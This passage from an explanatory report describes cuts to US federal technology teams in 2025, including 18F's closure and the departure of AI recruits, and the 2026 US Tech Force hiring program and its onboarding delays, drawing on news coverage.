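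GSA eliminated the entire 18F office at once. Thomas Shedd, the former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology group, emailed 18F's staff at about 1 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, to say that GSA had identified the office as "non-critical." Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) cited two affected employees who put the number of layoffs at about 90, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85. Shedd cited Trump's orders on layoffs and a GSA memo against "non-essential consulting." Weeks earlier, Musk had announced on X that 18F was "deleted," reposting an account that called it a "far left government computer office."

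18F's mixed record gave the administration an argument for closing it. The office had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and other federal bodies by its tenth anniversary, but Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) also described a "checkered history" that included several inspector general audits. *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE* (Heckman, 2025) reports that 80 former employees filed a class appeal in May 2025, claiming that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that the government had ignored reduction-in-force rules.

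18F's best-known projects were websites and online services such as Direct File, the IRS's free tax-filing program. When 18F closed, the government lost general software skill but probably few AI specialists.

Days after the closure, Shedd told the remaining technology staff that he would cut the group by half. An inspector general's report put the group's decline at 67% since January 25, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*. GSA as a whole shrank by 37% over the year.

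### Social Security and the IRS

The Social Security Administration and the IRS lost many more people than these teams did, but the available numbers don't separate technologists from other staff. GAO counted 8,146 departures from Social Security in 2025 and 91 hires. Nextgov/FCW reported that the agency's head wanted to strengthen its technology while shedding thousands of employees, and that some experts doubted technology could make up for the lost staff.

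The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, shrank by 26%. Nextgov/FCW warned that the cuts could complicate the IRS's plan to finish most of its modernization within two years. Outright dismissals account for little of Treasury's decline. Court documents from October 2025 showed about 1,446 terminations at the department, according to Fortune (2025), while GAO counted over 31,000 departures for the year.

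### How many AI recruits left

Several former officials told TIME that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the more than 200 AI experts hired under Biden (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, April 2025). Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated that only about 10% were still in government.

Quirarte was well placed to know the recruits but had resigned around February 12, 23 days into the new administration. The USDS dismissals and the closure of 18F came later, so the estimate must rest partly on what others reported. TIME published no list or agency data to support it.

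The Digital Corps offers a partial check on how the cuts affected AI staff. GSA (2024) reported that the program took on 70 fellows for two years in August 2024, more than 40 of them to work on AI-related projects as part of the surge. In late July 2026, 71 fellows graduated. Kuang (2026), who directs the program and has an interest in its success, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of them, about 62 people, were staying in full-time government jobs. Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* also counts 71 graduates but reports only that "some" were staying.

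This group of 71 graduates is almost certainly the class of August 2024, which began with 70 fellows. The first class had already graduated in 2024, according to GSA. The second, from July 2023, had only 48 members, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Unveils 3rd Cohort of 70 Digital Corps Fellows*, and was due to finish in 2025. The hiring freeze prevented a 2025 class, according to Wikipedia's article *United States Digital Corps*. At least one of the 71 graduates was not among the original 70, and may have been a fellow from an earlier class who finished late.

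Most of the class appears to have survived the cuts, despite the warnings of February 2025. At that time, Nextgov/FCW was reporting on phone calls, before official notices had gone out. GSA may have spared or reinstated some fellows, or most of the fellows who lost their jobs may have been from the class of 2023.

This makes Quirarte's 10% look too low, because 10% of 250 is 25 people and the Digital Corps alone probably kept more AI recruits than that. The broader claim that most were gone could still be true, since the AI Corps has very probably disbanded and USDS lost most of its staff. But the largest group was the 150 or more people whom agencies had hired themselves by March 2024, and no public source shows how many of them stayed.

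Nextgov/FCW reported from OPM data that nearly 20,000 technology employees, from help-desk staff to engineers, left their roles in 2025. That is about 80 times the size of the hiring surge. The story doesn't include the number of technologists the government hired that year, so the net loss is unknown. Across all occupations, the 22 agencies covered by GAO hired about one person for every three who left.

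Agency totals can also hide the loss of a small team. Homeland Security's workforce shrank by less than 1% in 2025, the smallest decline of the 22 agencies, even as the department was reportedly planning to cut its AI Corps.

### The arguments for and against

The administration presented the cuts as carrying out a mandate from voters to remove waste. In July 2025 Fields told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE had saved more than $170 billion. Nextgov/FCW pointed out that DOGE's public list of savings was full of mistakes, and later noted that federal spending still rose in 2025.

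A better argument for the cuts is that a smaller government could get more done with better software. GSA's leaders told technology staff that there would be more opportunity for automation as the workforce shrank, and its acting head wanted to use AI to reduce headcount. DOGE had some success with software. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its engineers built a website that let OPM stop sending paper retirement records to a Pennsylvania mine for storage.

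Critics answered that the government was firing the people who could build such things. Pahlka, who had welcomed DOGE's arrival in January, said after the February dismissals that USDS had lost some of the people best able to make government efficient. Dickerson predicted that agencies would rely more on contractors while losing the ability to hold them accountable. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's national AI office under Biden, told TIME that the firings would also make future recruits hesitate.

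The administration reportedly planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Supporters might reply that it was removing staff who were too cautious about AI. Frazier (2025) considered this argument in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* and objected that NIST mostly carries out policies set by others, so removing its experts would slow the president's own AI plans. The objection is persuasive, but Frazier also called the group "500 AI experts," when the 497 were probationary employees from across NIST.

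USDS interviewed its staff before making cuts, though badly. GSA employees said nobody there consulted the supervisors who knew the work. The administration soon wanted similar skills back. On April 3, 2025, about a month after 18F closed, OMB told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems. By early July, USDS was asking its remaining staff to recommend designers, product specialists and engineers.

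## The US Tech Force and the return to hiring

On December 15, 2025, the administration launched a recruitment drive of its own, the US Tech Force. It is meant to place about 1,000 technologists a year in agencies, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. OPM presented it as a way to secure American leadership in AI, which it called "the paramount national challenge of this generation." OPM (2025) titled its memo to agencies that day *Building the AI Workforce of the Future*, though the memo also covered project management fellows and student volunteers.

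### How a recruit reaches an agency

OPM does the recruiting and screening, and agencies do everything after that. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, and an analysis by LawAI describe these steps:

1. OPM advertises jobs that many agencies can fill. The first application window closed on February 2, 2026.
2. Applicants take a technical test from an outside provider, then go through a resume review and a technical interview.
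3. OPM puts those who pass on shared certificates, one for each type of job. In June 2026 the certificates held 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts.
4. Agencies pick people from the certificates, interview them and make their own offers.
5. The hiring agency runs the background check, employs the recruit, pays the salary out of its own budget and assigns the work.

Tech Force salaries run from $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*. All 911 candidates on the June certificates were up for GS-14 jobs, one grade below the top of the General Schedule. By comparison, the U.S. Digital Corps starts its fellows at GS-9, or $86,000 in Washington, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A person familiar with Tech Force told the publication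 that the candidates lack the usual experience and skills of a GS-14 employee, and that it was unclear how their pay would affect the morale of their new teams.

Agencies hire the recruits under Schedule A, outside the competitive service, so they do not have to formally rate and rank applicants. Recruits still need a background check and any required security clearance.

### The partner companies

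Nextgov/FCW reported at launch that about 20 companies were participating, but OPM's announcement names 29, including Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. OPM later added nine more. The companies offer training and mentoring. They also agree to consider former recruits for jobs, but Kupor told reporters that they had made no firm agreements to hire anyone, according to TechInformed.

Companies can also nominate their own engineering managers to lead the younger recruits. These managers take unpaid leave, become full-time federal employees and can later return to their old jobs. They don't have to sell their stock. They can keep earned stock awards that have not yet vested, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). In late May 2026 the program had at least 15 such managers in its pipeline, and the first was due to start the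 following week.

### Conflicts, DOGE and duplication

The first objection to the stock arrangement came from Rob Shriver, a former acting OPM director now at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, who asked Nextgov/FCW what rules would guard against conflicts of interest. He thought the question was especially pressing after DOGE took over agency systems and bypassed the regular procedures for access to data.

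Kupor answered that OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" and did not expect them to stop people from joining. That addresses recruitment more than Shriver's question. LawAI answers the question more fully, saying that the ordinary conflict rules apply, so recruits can't take outside pay or use their position to benefit themselves financially, and that agency ethics offices may have to review cases one by one. A manager who keeps stock in a cloud company, for example, should have to stay away from that company's contracts. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved the plan to let managers keep their deferred pay, which settles OPM's legal position, but each agency still has to police the conflicts.

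Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Nextgov/FCW that the government needed technologists partly because DOGE had driven out talented ones. Almost 20,000 technology employees left in 2025, about 20 for every place in the first Tech Force class. Agencies normally have to give priority to laid-off federal employees who apply, but Kupor said this rule doesn't cover Tech Force because of the hiring authority it uses.

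Moynihan also worried that the program could repeat the worst of DOGE's early days by bringing in people who don't understand or respect the legal limits on public work. The Tech Force website says the program has no "political mission." But OPM's announcement lists the US DOGE Service among the bodies leading the program, and many recruits will work in separate teams that report directly to agency heads. LawAI warned that such teams could become insular. This is a reason to watch them, but it isn't evidence that any recruit has misused data or systems.

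The third complaint was duplication, since USDS and the Digital Corps already brought in technologists for fixed terms. Kupor replied that Tech Force would be much bigger than USDS and would station people in agencies. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) similarly reports that agencies would hire the recruits directly. This differs from the Digital Corps, whose fellows work for GSA on loan to other agencies, but it matters less to the recruits than what happens after two years. The Digital Corps aims to move its fellows into permanent federal jobs, while Tech Force comes with no such expectation.

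The overlap with the Digital Corps was also partly theoretical by then, because that program had not taken on a new class since Trump returned to office. Kupor still spoke at its graduation in July 2026 and said the government "has starved for talent," according to Nextgov/FCW. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026), published in Government Executive, traces Kupor's wider recruiting methods back to the Biden administration, namely job sites for students, multi-agency postings and technology programs.

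### From 10 recruits to 500

Many press reports repeated the hope that the first class would be filled by the end of March 2026. OPM's formal schedule was slower, with a pilot group by spring and the full 1,000 by September, according to LawAI. The program missed both deadlines for reaching 1,000.

| Date in 2026 | Hired | Onboarded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 180 to 200 | About 10 | Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop |
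| June | No figure | About 60 | FedScoop |
| Around the start of August | About 300 | No figure | Nextgov/FCW |
| November 17 | No figure | About 500 | Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop |

The first recruit started work in early May, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). Later that month the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, predicted that over 100 would be at work in June and 300 to 500 by the end of summer. The number at work in June was well short of his prediction. OPM's figure of 300 hired, which it gave Nextgov/FCW in answer to a question, is harder to judge because in May "hired" included people still waiting to start. If OPM used the word the same way again, fewer than 300 were at work.

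Kupor gave the November figure at FedTalks, a technology conference. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported it in Nextgov/FCW, and *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026) reported it in FedScoop. Both articles rely on the same speaker at the same event, so they don't provide two independent counts. If the figures are accurate, about 440 people started between June and mid-November, or nearly 90 a month. At that pace, the first class would fill in spring 2027.

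### Why it took so long

Kupor, a former venture capitalist, blamed a "heavyweight process" and told Nextgov/FCW that agency personnel offices were confused about which rules applied. They were also unused to hiring from a central list. Eric Sidle, chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, praised the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. But the department had to overhaul its hiring process first, and it was only just reaching background checks in late May.

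The June memo to agencies lists where OPM thought candidates were getting stuck: the availability of interview panels, questions about classification, confirmation of funding, the start of security checks and the capacity to onboard people. Agencies are responsible for all of these. OPM had 911 screened candidates on its certificates that month and about 60 recruits at work, so a shortage of qualified people can't explain the delay.

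LawAI estimates that clearances can add two to six months or more. Money is another obstacle because Tech Force came without a salary budget, so agencies had to find the funds at short notice. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding took a long time even after Tech Force had supplied the candidates.

Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, GSA's program for checking the security of cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. GSA temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post, according to Alder. His complaint implies that the preference still applies to these Schedule A jobs, although it would not under direct hire. The complaint does not show how many hires the preference delayed, and veterans' groups could fairly answer that the preference is meant to give veterans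 an advantage.

LawAI had predicted much of this in early 2026. To shorten the wait, it suggested interim clearances, which let people start work before the final decision, and a dedicated appropriation from Congress. It also worried that agencies would waste time competing for the same candidates. OPM could prevent that with a matching system like the one that assigns new doctors to hospitals, in which both sides rank their choices.

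LawAI based its warning on the Presidential Management Fellows, a graduate recruitment program that the government closed in 2025. In that program too, OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whom to hire. Over its last ten years, about half of the finalists on average never got a federal job. LawAI attributed this partly to slow hiring and partly to an $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each hire.

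Two more of LawAI's proposals concern the expertise the government retains after recruits' two-year terms. One would let former recruits take permanent federal jobs without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. The other would send some existing federal staff to the partner companies for a year or two. Interim clearances would probably have helped most at the Defense Department, but they would have done little for Housing and Urban Development, where hiring stalled before background checks began.

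### NASA Force, War Force and the staffing plans

OPM has kept expanding the program while the first class fills. NASA Force, a version for the space agency, began in March 2026, and OPM added a cybersecurity track in April. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* found "a lot of promise" in this kind of shared recruitment. Kupor wants to make it a model for the whole government.

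The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, followed with War Force on June 30. Graham (2026) covered the launch for Nextgov/FCW in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. The program seeks "forward-deployed engineers," who work alongside the people who use their software. Recruits serve two years and help carry out the department's AI strategy, according to Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026).

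The size of War Force is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* describes hundreds of hires, but OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* mentions only a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants." Applications closed after ten days, on July 10. Applicants had to be eligible for a secret or top-secret clearance, so the program could face the longest of the delays that LawAI described.

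On July 30, OPM told agencies to make room for technologists in their fiscal 2027 staffing plans. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Nextgov/FCW, August 2026) reports that agencies must set aside both jobs and payroll money for technology staff and identify the posts they plan to fill through Tech Force. This addresses one cause of delay, since a manager with a reserved budget doesn't have to look for funds after finding a candidate.

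The guidance also sets a government-wide target that at least 33% of external hires be early-career workers. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) requires an agency that expects to miss the target to explain why in writing and give a schedule for catching up. Nextgov/FCW noted that the share of federal employees under 30 fell in 2025, which the Partnership for Public Service blamed on the hiring freeze and the dismissals of probationary staff.

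OPM has told agencies to place new jobs, including technology jobs, outside the Washington area where they can, but all three Tech Force certificates in June were for Washington. Defense One reports that most War Force posts are there too.

Agencies are also recruiting outside the program. Bracken (2026) reported in the FedScoop article *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* that a Treasury unit that provides shared services was looking for IT staff in November, after the department's cuts. That same month, Kupor said more departments would get their own Tech Force tracks, similar to NASA Force.

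### Compared with the 2023-24 surge

| | AI Talent Surge | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Mixed, from early-career fellows to senior specialists | Mostly early-career, but at GS-14 |
| Screening | Mostly by each agency | Central, by OPM |
| Length of service | Permanent jobs and fixed terms | Up to two years |
| First five months | At least 172 hired | About 200 hired, 10 onboarded |
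| After about a year | Over 250 | About 500 onboarded after 11 months |
| Who counts | AI and AI-enabling roles | All technologists in the program |

Tech Force started more slowly than the surge and then overtook it. The surge could use existing vacancies and fellowships, while OPM had to build a testing system and persuade agencies to use its certificates. During the surge under Biden, Schedule A covered temporary support jobs but not technical AI posts, according to Government Executive, whereas Tech Force uses it to hire engineers.

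None of OPM's counts separates AI staff from other technologists, so the larger total doesn't show that Tech Force has brought in twice as many AI specialists. The June certificates list all 911 candidates in the general IT series, 2210, under three job titles that don't mention AI. Most of the candidates would probably have counted as AI-enabling under the surge's loose definition, which included software engineers and product managers.

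The known assignments are also mixed. Kupor wants recruits at OPM to use data science to find fraud in federal employees' health insurance, and he told reporters at the launch that others would build a digital platform for children's savings accounts. At an OPM roundtable, technology chiefs from several departments presented case studies of recruits working on modernization. War Force has the clearest AI focus, but without a breakdown by duties, nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 500 work on AI.
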